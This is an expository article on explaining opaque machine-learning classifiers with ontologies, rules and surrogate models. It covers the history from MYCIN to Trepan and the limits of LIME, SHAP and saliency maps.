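# Ontologies and rules as explanations of machine learning classifiers

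## Opaque classifiers, ontologies and rules: the basic ideas

A classifier is a function, learned from examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Many of the most accurate are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network made a particular decision. Some researchers in explainable AI try to explain such decisions by describing the classifier's behaviour in a symbolic language, as rules, trees or logical definitions. They take their terms from an ontology, a formal description of the categories and relations in a domain.

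Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "zoo" and someone asks why. One common answer is a map that highlights the pixels that weighed most in the decision. Another is a rule, such as that images depicting a wild animal are labelled "zoo". Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, suggest that people may find such a rule more intuitive than a set of pixel importances. Someone reading the map has to recognise a wolf in the highlighted patch and then guess whether the wolf, its fur or the bars in front of it mattered. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also objects that such a map shows which part of an image matters but not what the network does with it.

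The classifier received pixels, so the words "wild animal" in the sentence have to come from somewhere else, as does the knowledge that wolves and zebras are wild animals. Those who propose symbolic explanations accept this dependence on outside vocabulary and knowledge. In *Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers Using Knowledge Graphs*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Dervakos and colleagues (2024) want explanations in terms independent of the classifier's own features, partly because the same classifier can then be explained in detail to one audience and more coarsely to another. It is harder to say whether such terms can describe what the classifier really does, and the answer depends on what one means by an explanation.

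### Opacity, raw features and surrogates

In notation, a classifier is a function F: D → C, where D is the set of possible inputs and C the set of labels. (Much of the literature calls the members of C "classes". Ontologies use that word for something else, so "label" is safer.)

Rudin says a classifier can be opaque, or a "black box", either because its function is too complicated for any person to comprehend or because it is proprietary. Publishing a secret scoring formula would make it understandable if it were only three lines long, but publishing a deep network would do little, because even the company that owns it can't comprehend it. Many explanation methods work for both kinds of classifier, since they only involve feeding in inputs and recording the labels that come out.

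Raw features are the input values as the classifier receives them, such as the brightness of a pixel, a coded column in a table, or a sample of a sound wave. Liartis and colleagues describe a classifier that takes a recording of a patient's cough and predicts whether the patient should seek medical advice. An explanation in terms of the audio signal might help an engineer, but most doctors could not use it, because they talk about symptoms such as sore throats and dry coughs.

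A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and does not change the classifier. It is local if it accounts for one decision ("this photograph got the label 'zoo' because it depicts a wolf") and global if it covers the classifier's whole behaviour ("photographs that depict a wild animal get the label 'zoo'").

One way to get a global explanation is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the opaque model a teacher h and the surrogate a pupil g. The pupil comes from a family of models that people can read, such as decision trees, rule lists or linear models with few terms. Training balances matching h's outputs against keeping g small. For example, a bank could train a short decision tree on its network's approvals and refusals, rather than on whether borrowers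 repaid, and then read the tree.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity:

fidelity = (inputs on which g and h give the same label) ÷ (all inputs tested)

The tested inputs are normally a finite sample. The survey contrasts this with the much stronger requirement that g(x) = h(x) for every x in the domain, and notes that there are intermediate requirements. For a local surrogate, researchers compute the score only on inputs near the one being explained.

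An explanation is faithful if it names what the classifier relies on. An explanation can have a perfect fidelity score without being faithful, as an invented case with four photographs shows. The classifier labels a photograph "zoo" whenever it shows a fence, and nothing else affects the label. The proposed explanation is the rule "if the photograph depicts a wild animal, the label is 'zoo'; otherwise it is 'not zoo'".

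| Photograph | Wild animal | Fence | Label from the classifier | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf behind a fence | yes | yes | zoo | zoo |
| Zebra behind a fence | yes | yes | zoo | zoo |
| Dog on a sofa | no | no | not zoo | not zoo |
| Cat on a carpet | no | no | not zoo | not zoo |

The rule agrees with the classifier on all four inputs but is wrong about the cause of the classifier's output. A fifth photograph, of a wolf in an open forest, would expose the error, because the rule gives "zoo" and the classifier gives "not zoo". Fidelity would then drop to four out of five. More varied inputs therefore help, but only if some have one of the two properties without the other. If every wild animal in the collection stands behind a fence, sampling more photographs from it will not expose the error, and someone has to paint out a fence or look inside the network.

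Rudin's higher-stakes example is models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. These models mostly use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. Both features correlate with race, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which would mislead a judge who read it. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. This is an objection to ProPublica's inference, and COMPAS could still depend on race. Rudin would prefer to call such surrogates "summaries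 of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for something stronger.

Recent evidence suggests that the gap is wide in practice. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one that a researcher wants to explain. They compared eleven models in pairs on yes-or-no questions about short passages. First they measured how well one model's preference for "yes" over "no" predicted the other's. Then they deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time and measured whether the same deletions shifted both models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair scored 0.72 on the answers and 0.45 on the effect of the deletions. Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed on which sentence led to it. However, part of the agreement on answers arises because two competent models will both tend to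 be right. When the researchers compared only questions with the same true answer, the gap between the two scores narrowed, and where both models had answered correctly, the score for deletions was higher than the score for answers.

The literature uses these terms loosely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classes the comparison of a surrogate's outputs with the original's as "output faithfulness", which is fidelity in the sense above. Fidelity also differs from accuracy. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

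These problems also affect the symbolic methods. Liartis and colleagues admit that one cannot know whether a classifier uses the terms in which an explanation describes it. In their cough example, if every patient with a sore throat also had a short recording, the data could not separate the two, and a rule about sore throats might really be a rule about recording length. The symbolic methods do let the user choose which properties to test the classifier for.

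### A small ontology

An ontology supplies the vocabulary and also fixes how its terms hang together. The smallest useful one has a single general statement and a few facts. This one is from Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*:

- Wolf ⊑ WildAnimal (every wolf is a wild animal)
- Image(a) (a is an image)
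- depicts(a, b) (a depicts b)
- Wolf(b) (b is a wolf)

Logicians call the general part the TBox, for "terminological box", and the facts about particular things the ABox, for "assertional box". Here the TBox is the first line and the ABox is the other three. A program can infer from the first and last lines that b is a wild animal, and with the third it can infer that image a depicts a wild animal, which nobody recorded. Without the TBox the inference fails, because nothing connects the word "wolf" with the term WildAnimal. An explanation can therefore mention wild animals even when the person who annotated the photograph wrote only "wolf". Dervakos and colleagues base their formal test of the zoo rule on such inferences.

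A TBox can specify the properties of relations as well as a hierarchy of categories. In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) sketch an ontology of a university in which every professor is a researcher with a tenured position. The relation "collaborates with" is symmetric, so if Bob collaborates with Mike, Mike also collaborates with Bob. The relation "supervised by" is asymmetric, so if Bob is supervised by Mike, Mike is not supervised by Bob.

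Facts of the ABox kind are easy to draw as a graph, with things as nodes and relations as arrows between them. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define a knowledge graph along these lines in *Knowledge Graphs*, though they concede that the definition remains contentious. One arrow can represent "Santiago is the capital of Chile", but a knowledge graph needs an ontology or rules to represent a general statement such as "All capitals are cities". From these two statements, a program can add that Santiago is a city.

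The symbols above belong to description logic, a family of languages for writing ontologies. Its basic elements are ontology classes such as Wolf, relations such as depicts, and individuals such as a and b. The following symbols combine these elements.

| Symbol | Example | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| ⊑ | Wolf ⊑ WildAnimal | every wolf is a wild animal |
| ⊓ | Wolf ⊓ Young | things that are wolves and are young |
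| ⊔ | Wolf ⊔ Zebra | things that are wolves or zebras |
| ¬ | ¬WildAnimal | things that are not wild animals |
| ∃ | ∃depicts.WildAnimal | things that depict at least one wild animal |
| ∀ | ∀depicts.WildAnimal | things that depict nothing except wild animals |

The symbol ⊑ makes a statement, which is true or false. The other five make class expressions, which pick out sets of things, and they can nest. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, obtained expressions like these for photographs of scenes:

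- ∃contains.Window: contains a window
- ∀contains.¬Floor: everything it contains is something other than a floor, or in ordinary English, it contains no floor
- ∀contains.(¬Furniture ⊓ ¬IndustrialSupply): contains neither furniture nor industrial supplies

The symbol ∀ has a trap in it. A blank photograph satisfies ∀depicts.WildAnimal, because it depicts nothing that could be an exception.

Each expression can be translated into first-order logic. Wolf ⊑ WildAnimal becomes ∀x (Wolf(x) → WildAnimal(x)), and ∃depicts.WildAnimal becomes ∃y (depicts(x, y) ∧ WildAnimal(y)), which is a condition on x. Description logics can express only part of what first-order logic can. This restriction makes them decidable, so a program can always determine in finite time whether a statement follows. The description logic EL, which many biomedical ontologies use, is more restricted still. It keeps ⊓ and ∃ but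 drops ⊔, ¬ and ∀, and reasoning in it takes only polynomial time.

A statement follows from an ontology if it holds in every situation that the TBox and ABox permit. The four lines above therefore do not imply that image a depicts only wild animals, because the image may also contain a zookeeper whom nobody recorded.

### Rules with and without variables

A propositional rule has the form "if p₁, p₂ and so on all hold, then q holds", where each part is a complete statement. An example about one loan application is "if income is low and debt is high, then the label is 'refuse'". Each statement is either true or false of the application, and the rule does not use the internal structure of the statements.

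A first-order Horn rule has variables, which stand for things and let several conditions concern the same thing. The zoo explanation in this form is:

Image(x), depicts(x, y), WildAnimal(y) → Zoo(x)

The commas mean "and". If x is an image, and x depicts some y, and y is a wild animal, then x gets the label "zoo". The conditions on the left are the body of the rule, and the single conclusion on the right is its head. Because the arrow runs only from body to head, the rule gives a sufficient condition for the label, and other images can receive it for other reasons.

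The variables matter once an explanation concerns how things in a picture relate to each other. For one image classifier, Dervakos and colleagues found a rule that comes, slightly shortened, to this:

contains(x, y), Animal(y), wears(y, z), Artifact(z) → Domestic(x)

Pictures that contain an animal wearing something man-made, such as a dog in a collar or a cat in a bow tie, get the label "domestic". (The original rule also has the condition contains(x, z), which requires the worn object to be in the picture.) Let A be the proposition "the picture contains an animal" and W be "something in the picture wears an artifact". A and W together do not express the rule, because both are true of a photograph in which a man in a hat walks past a stray dog that wears nothing. The variable y in the original rule requires the animal and the wearer to be the same object. A programmer could define a single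 proposition for "contains an animal that wears something", but would have to think of it in advance, and the rule language would not represent its connection to A. Another option is to number the objects in each picture and write one rule for each ordered pair, which takes ninety rules for ten objects. For pictures of coloured cubes and cylinders, Dervakos and colleagues reproduced their rules in a flat table format, but needed a large number of them.

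Description logic can express the same condition without variables, as ∃contains.(Animal ⊓ ∃wears.Artifact), so the two notations overlap a good deal. But a Horn rule can describe an animal that chews the thing it wears by repeating the variable z, as in wears(y, z), chews(y, z). A class expression built from the six symbols above cannot require the thing worn and the thing chewed to be the same. Horn rules, however, have no ¬ or ∀.

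Software needs these statements in agreed formats. The Resource Description Framework (RDF) represents facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. Different programs can exchange these triples without loss of meaning, according to the *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), a guide from the web standards body W3C. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is for writing ontologies and is based on description logic. Datalog derives new facts from stored ones using Horn rules, often to query a database. The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) adds Horn rules to an OWL ontology so that the rules and the ontology share one vocabulary.

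### How a hierarchy shortens an explanation

Suppose the behaviour of a network comes to two propositional rules:

oak ∧ q → r
maple ∧ q → r

If an ontology adds that every oak is a tree and every maple is a tree, one rule can replace both:

tree ∧ q → r

Sarker and colleagues use this example to argue that background knowledge makes explanations more concise. They took the pattern from *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge* by Labaf, Hitzler and Evans, in which ripe apples and ripe bananas can be harvested and "fruit" is the general term for both. The more cases a general term covers, the more rules it can replace. In the cough example, the classifier recommends medical advice for three patients who each have a sore throat and one other symptom, which is breathlessness, a dry cough or a loose cough. SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms,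 classes all three of these symptoms as lung findings, so the three rules can be replaced by one that recommends medical advice for a patient with a sore throat and a lung finding.

According to Labaf and colleagues, such a replacement is safe exactly when, for every possible input, the short rules and the background knowledge together give the same outputs as the long rules alone. The tree rule meets this condition if oaks and maples are the only trees that the network can receive. It fails if the inputs also include pines and the ontology classes them as trees, because a pine with property q then gets r from the short rule but not from the long ones. The term "lung finding" carries the same risk because it covers many conditions that none of the patients had. A general term can also be less clear than the specific terms it replaces. A patient may well know what a dry cough is but not what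 counts as a lung finding. Confalonieri and Guizzardi warn that an ontology is not automatically easy to understand and may itself need an explanation.

Background knowledge can also allow more than one minimal set of rules to reproduce the network. Without it, there is exactly one such set, provided that switching on more inputs never switches an output off. Labaf and colleagues rely on an earlier proof for this. But suppose a rule has ten conditions and the ontology offers two more general terms for each. Choosing one term per condition gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different short rules. All are exact, so they cannot be ranked by fidelity.

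## From expert systems to rules extracted from neural networks, 1970s to 1990s

Researchers used rules to explain computer decisions well before they had opaque classifiers to explain. The expert systems of the 1970s reached their conclusions by applying if-then rules that human specialists had helped to write, so a programmer could explain a conclusion by printing the rules the system had just used. These explanations were faithful by construction, because the printed rules had produced the decision, but users still had trouble with the explanations.

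### Explanation in MYCIN

The best-known of these systems is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give a typical rule in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

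MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, the program collected the rules with conclusions about its identity and turned their conditions into new goals. It settled each goal by applying further rules or asking the physician. A "history tree" recorded every goal, the rules tried for it and whether they succeeded.

MYCIN produced its explanations by moving around this tree. In one sample consultation, it asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, and if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves one level up and prints the rule that uses the family to work out the exact organism. The command HOW moves down. When the physician asks how MYCIN established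 one of the three conditions, it names the rule it used. When the physician asks about another, the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

Nobody had to write an English explanation for a new rule, because the programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic functions, and each function had a sentence template with blanks.

But MYCIN's WHY command had a narrow meaning. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that the program translated it as a request for the rule in which the current goal appears and for what that rule concludes. A physician who wanted to know why the rule itself was true could not find out. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, report a usage in which a "why" explanation justifies a conclusion and a "how" explanation traces the system's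 workings. By that usage, both of MYCIN's commands gave "how" explanations.

### The reasons behind the rules

Clancey ran into this problem while building GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. The rule puzzled Clancey from the start. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) describes an essay from April 1975 on why it was so hard to understand. The missing reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, so nobody had included it.

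Clancey doubts that the physicians had reasoned through these steps and then left them out, because physicians asked to justify rules that they believed and followed very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. The middle steps hardly vary from one patient to the next, so an expert doesn't need to think about them, but a student does, if only to remember the rule. Even a false reason can help a student remember. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because they had learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, an explanation that biologists had since discredited.

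Adding more detail does not necessarily help either, since the tetracycline story soon leads into chemical bonding. Clancey thinks that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already know, and this often means moving to more general terms. Another MYCIN rule says that if the white blood cell count is below 2.5, the infection may come from E. coli or two other named bacteria. Clancey expands it as follows:

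low white cell count → leukopenia → immunosuppression → weakened defences → infection by organisms normally found in the body → gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae → E. coli and the other two

The chain moves through increasingly general descriptions of the patient, then through increasingly specific kinds of bacteria. Most of its links are the kind of knowledge that an ontology holds, but MYCIN lacked them. The term "leukopenia" never appeared in its rules, and nothing in its knowledge base stated that E. coli is a bacterium.

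Clancey considered adding the missing steps to the rules, but saw that rules that had to establish each step would diagnose badly. A physician usually can't observe how an organism travelled through the body, and infers the route after making the diagnosis. Clancey instead kept MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and wrote a separate program that explained each rule as a step in the general course of an infection.

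In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. High calcium (hypercalcemia) makes the drug more dangerous, so the program reduced the dose. It generated its explanation by translating its code into English, stating that it set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75" and added hypercalcemia to a list of reasons. A doctor could learn the arithmetic and some of the record keeping from this, but not why high calcium calls for a lower dose. Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

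In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked about its methods, and some wanted justifications, such as why it recommended a temporary reduction. Others did not understand the program's questions. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function covered a patient whose kidneys worked abnormally but steadily. Swartout describes the trials as informal and did no formal analysis, so they are evidence of what kinds of questions come up but not of how often.

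XPLAIN supplied the justifications by generating the advice program automatically and recording how it did so. It drew on a "domain model" of causal facts and a set of "domain principles", which were general procedures. The model included the fact that both digitalis and high calcium make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. One principle was to lower the dose of a drug for patients with a finding that adds to one of the drug's harmful effects. XPLAIN used the model to identify high calcium and low potassium as such findings, wrote code for each and stored the facts it had used. A doctor who typed "why" when the new program prompted for the potassium level could then read about the effect on the heart as well as the reduction in dose.

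XPLAIN could not clear up confusion over the meaning of a term, and it needed someone to write down the medical knowledge first. A neural network learns from examples instead, so there is no written record of reasons to consult.

### Demands that learned results be readable

Machine learning could reduce the labour of writing rules by hand, and some researchers wanted the learned results to remain readable. Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, proposed a "comprehensibility postulate". It requires the descriptions a computer learns from examples to be symbolic and to resemble, in meaning and structure, what a human expert might write after seeing the same things. Each part should be a single "chunk" of information that translates directly into natural language. Although the postulate requires more than symbolic form, the tetracycline rule that baffled Clancey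 would probably satisfy it, because the rule came from experts.

Donald Michie proposed a stricter test in 1988. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate his three criteria:

- Weak: the system predicts better as it receives more data.
- Strong: it also provides what it has learned in symbolic form.
- Ultra-strong: it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

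Only the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment with people. According to Muggleton and colleagues, their own attempt to meet it, thirty years later, was the first to be documented. They add that definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to drop comprehensibility and keep predictive accuracy, which was easy to measure.

### Early rule extraction

People who wanted a readable model could train a decision tree, but neural networks predicted better on some problems, according to Craven (1996) in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. Rule extraction was an attempt to keep that advantage by training a network first and then translating it into something a person could read.

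One way to do this is to translate the network unit by unit. Each unit multiplies its inputs a₁, a₂ and so on by learned weights, and adds the results to a constant θ, called the bias:

net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + θ

The unit then converts the net input into an activation between 0 and 1. If one treats the unit as a switch that is on whenever the net input is above zero, one can list the combinations of inputs that turn it on. Suppose a unit has six yes-or-no inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of −2.5. It is on when at least three inputs are on. Describing this with rules of the form "if a and b and c, then on" takes twenty rules, one for each choice of three inputs from six. A network has many units, and a single unit that needs at least five of ten inputs takes 252 rules.

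Craven and Shavlik report in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that rule sets of this kind were typically far too complex to understand. Many other methods of the time worked only on networks with a special architecture or training procedure.

### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik's own algorithm, Trepan, builds a decision tree as a surrogate for the network. It ignores the network's weights and uses the network only as an "oracle" that supplies a label for any input. It first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's labels, even where the network is wrong.

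An ordinary decision tree learner has fewer examples to work with after each test. If it starts with 1,000 examples and each test divides them evenly, about 31 are left after five tests, and it has to use those to choose the sixth. Trepan can generate more examples by creating new inputs and having the network label them. To create an input for a node, it draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, with the tests on the path from the root as constraints. In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test.

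Because Trepan draws each feature separately, it can produce inputs that break up features that always go together in the data. In the earlier example of wild animals behind fences, it could produce a wolf without a fence, provided that "wolf" and "fence" were input columns. It can also produce impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, and then part of the tree may describe what the network does with them.

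To choose a test, Trepan measures how well each candidate separates the labels. The measure starts from entropy, which is 0 when all the inputs in a set S have the same label and, with two labels, reaches its maximum of 1 when they are evenly mixed. If p_c is the share of inputs in S with label c, then

H(S) = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

The information gain of a test T is the amount by which it reduces entropy on average. If T divides S into subsets S₁, S₂ and so on, then

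IG(T, S) = H(S) − Σ_i (|S_i| / |S|) H(S_i)

Suppose 1,000 loan applications reach a node, and the network approves 500 and refuses 500, so H(S) = 1. Two candidate tests divide them as follows.

| Test | Answer | Approved | Refused | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 30,000? | yes | 450 | 150 | 0.811 |
| | no | 50 | 350 | 0.544 |
| Owns a home? | yes | 300 | 200 | 0.971 |
| | no | 200 | 300 | 0.971 |

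For income, the average entropy after the test is 0.6 × 0.811 + 0.4 × 0.544 = 0.704, and the gain is 1 − 0.704 = 0.296. For home ownership, the gain is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029. Trepan uses a variant called the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the entropy of the branch sizes. The 600–400 division for income has an entropy of 0.971 and the 500–500 division for home ownership has an entropy of 1. The ratios are therefore 0.305 for income and 0.029 for home ownership, so income is the better test by both measures.

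Trepan then tries to improve the winning test by turning it into an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. The search repeatedly adds a condition to the list and either keeps m the same or raises it by one. From the income test, it could move to 1-of-{high income, owns a home}, which requires at least one condition, or to 2-of-{high income, owns a home}, which requires both. It keeps a change if the gain ratio improves. This format suits neural networks because the unit that took twenty rules to describe above needs only one 3-of-6 test.

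The chosen test creates new nodes, and Trepan has to decide which to work on next. Most tree learners finish one branch before starting another. Trepan goes to the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated fidelity on those inputs. A node that receives 40 per cent of inputs with fidelity 0.95 scores 0.02. One that receives 10 per cent with fidelity 0.70 scores 0.03, so it goes first.

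Trepan turns a node into a leaf once further queries show with enough confidence that nearly all the inputs reaching it get the same label. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required 95 per cent of the inputs to share a label, with 95 per cent confidence. Trepan stops when no nodes are left to expand or when the tree reaches a size limit, which they set at 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a test).

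### What Trepan achieved

Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the data. Two of their four data sets were records of heart patients (303 examples) and stretches of DNA that may or may not code for proteins (20,000 examples). The figures are averages over repeated training and testing.

| | Heart disease | Protein coding |
|---|---|---|
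| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy of the C4.5 tree | 71.0% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy of the Trepan tree | 81.8% | 91.4% |
| Fidelity of the Trepan tree | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Internal nodes, C4.5 | 17.5 | 155.0 |
| Internal nodes, Trepan | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| Conditions in all tests, C4.5 | 17.5 | 155.0 |
| Conditions in all tests, Trepan | 20.8 | 36.0 |

On both data sets, a tree trained to imitate the network predicted the true labels better than a tree trained on the true labels. Although the networks were small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units, the protein-coding tree disagreed with its network on about one input in thirteen. The lowest fidelity across the four data sets was 85.7 per cent.

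The difference in size is less impressive given that Trepan was limited to 15 internal nodes, while C4.5 had no limit. On the heart data, the Trepan trees contained slightly more conditions than the C4.5 trees. Craven and Shavlik call comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and count nodes and conditions instead. Those counts are enough for Michie's strong criterion but not for the ultra-strong one, and experiments on how people read such trees came later.

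### Propositional rules, size and vocabulary

Each test in a Trepan tree refers to fixed input columns, so the tree is equivalent to a set of propositional rules. Another of the four data sets concerned promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to copy a gene, and each of its 57 columns gave the base at one position. A tree can test whether position 12 holds a T. But to express "the sequence TATAAT occurs somewhere", it would need separate conditions for each of the 52 places where the sequence could start, while a rule with variables could express this with one general condition.

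Tree size also remained a problem. Craven and Shavlik concede that in some domains only a very large tree can describe a network with high fidelity. In those domains, limiting the tree's size makes it easier to read but less faithful to the network. The m-of-n tests make a tree look shorter, but a reader who wants to know exactly which inputs pass a 5-of-10 test must still consider 252 combinations of five conditions.

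The most important limit for ontologies is the vocabulary. A tree extracted from a network trained on blood tests might contain the condition "white cell count below 2.5", but it could not mention leukopenia or weakened defences unless someone had added a column for them. This is the same gap that Clancey found in MYCIN. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, later modified Trepan to prefer input features that an ontology links to more general terms. A classifier of photographs has no such features because its input columns are pixels, so Trepan can only build a tree that tests the brightness of one pixel after another.

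## Why explanations in raw input features are hard to follow

Trepan could only use the input columns of the network it described. The same restriction applies to the explanation methods that spread from 2016, which score each input feature for its part in a single decision. These explanations often confuse people, even though the scores are presented as a short bar chart or a coloured picture, which looks much easier to read than a tree with 15 tests. Much of the confusion comes from the features themselves. The same methods have worked well in experiments where participants already understood the features.

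### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one decision by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. The method starts by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise, which need not be the features the classifier uses. In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are superpixels, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches. It records the classifier's score for each copy and looks for the linear model g that minimises

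Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy of the original, z′ marks each part of the original as present (1) or absent (0) in z, and f(z) is the classifier's score. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) decreases with D, the distance between z and the original, and σ determines how quickly it decreases.

Suppose a spam filter gives the message "free holiday photos" a score of 0.8. Without "free" the score is 0.2, without "holiday" it is 0.6, and without "photos" it is 0.9. A linear model with a constant of 0.1 and weights of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.1 reproduces all four scores. A bar chart of these weights has a long bar for "free", a shorter one for "holiday", and an even shorter one in the opposite direction for "photos".

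The chart shows roughly how much each word raised or lowered the score of this message, but not how words affect the scores of other messages. The word "free", for example, may have no effect in a message about a free afternoon. The linear model can also fit the classifier badly even for inputs close to the original, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Some behaviour cannot be explained with the chosen parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain the label.

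"Why Should I Trust You?" tests whether LIME names the words a classifier uses by training logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction depends on at most ten words. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. A simpler procedure that removed one word after another did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often left a tree's prediction unchanged. This is good evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful for small models, but nobody has a list of the right words to compare with for a large network.

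### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, treats the features as the team and the classifier's score as the winnings.

Let v(S) be the classifier's average score when the features in the set S keep the values of the person in question and the remaining features take values from other people. How much a feature adds depends on which features are already fixed, so the Shapley value averages its contribution over every order in which one could fix them. For feature i out of n, that comes to

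φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i.

Two features have only two possible orders, so one can do the calculation by hand. Suppose two banks' classifiers each give a refusal score of 0.90 to the same applicant, who has a low income and high debts.

| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
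| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Income and debt | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At Bank A, fixing income first adds 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, and fixing it second adds 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. Debt adds 0.10 if fixed first and 0.50 if fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The two values add up to 0.70, the gap between this applicant's score and the average score.

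At Bank B, income adds 0.40 and debt adds 0.30 in either order. The applicant therefore gets the same chart from both banks. But Bank A mostly penalises the combination of low income and high debt, while Bank B penalises each separately. Replacing the applicant's income with other people's lowers the average score to 0.30 at Bank A but only to 0.50 at Bank B. A reader couldn't work out this difference from the chart. A rule such as "if income is low and debt is high, refuse" would at least include the combination.

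Readers may also wrongly infer causes from such a chart. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) notes that importance scores convey a sense of causality. The 0.40 for income describes how the classifier responds to the number in the income column, and is not evidence that low income makes people default.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps, or maps of the important pixels, use the gradient. If S is the score for "zoo" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows

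Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A value of 3 means that changing the pixel's brightness by 0.01 would change the score by about 0.03. The software draws large values in bright colours, and the result often looks like a glow around an object.

A gradient saliency map shows where small changes to the image would affect the classifier's score most, but not what would happen if a whole object disappeared, which is closer to what most people want to know. A decisive region can stay dark on the map because the score has levelled off and small changes no longer move it. Other saliency methods deal with this in various ways. LIME also presents its explanation as an image with highlighted patches.

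### Where the difficulty comes from

These problems also occur with models much simpler than neural networks. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on work with specialists in five fields. One project was a tool for social workers who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse. It used a linear regression, which is about as transparent as a model can be, to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The social workers were still confused, mostly by the features rather than by the model or the type of explanation. Features can have several kinds of problems, which need different remedies.

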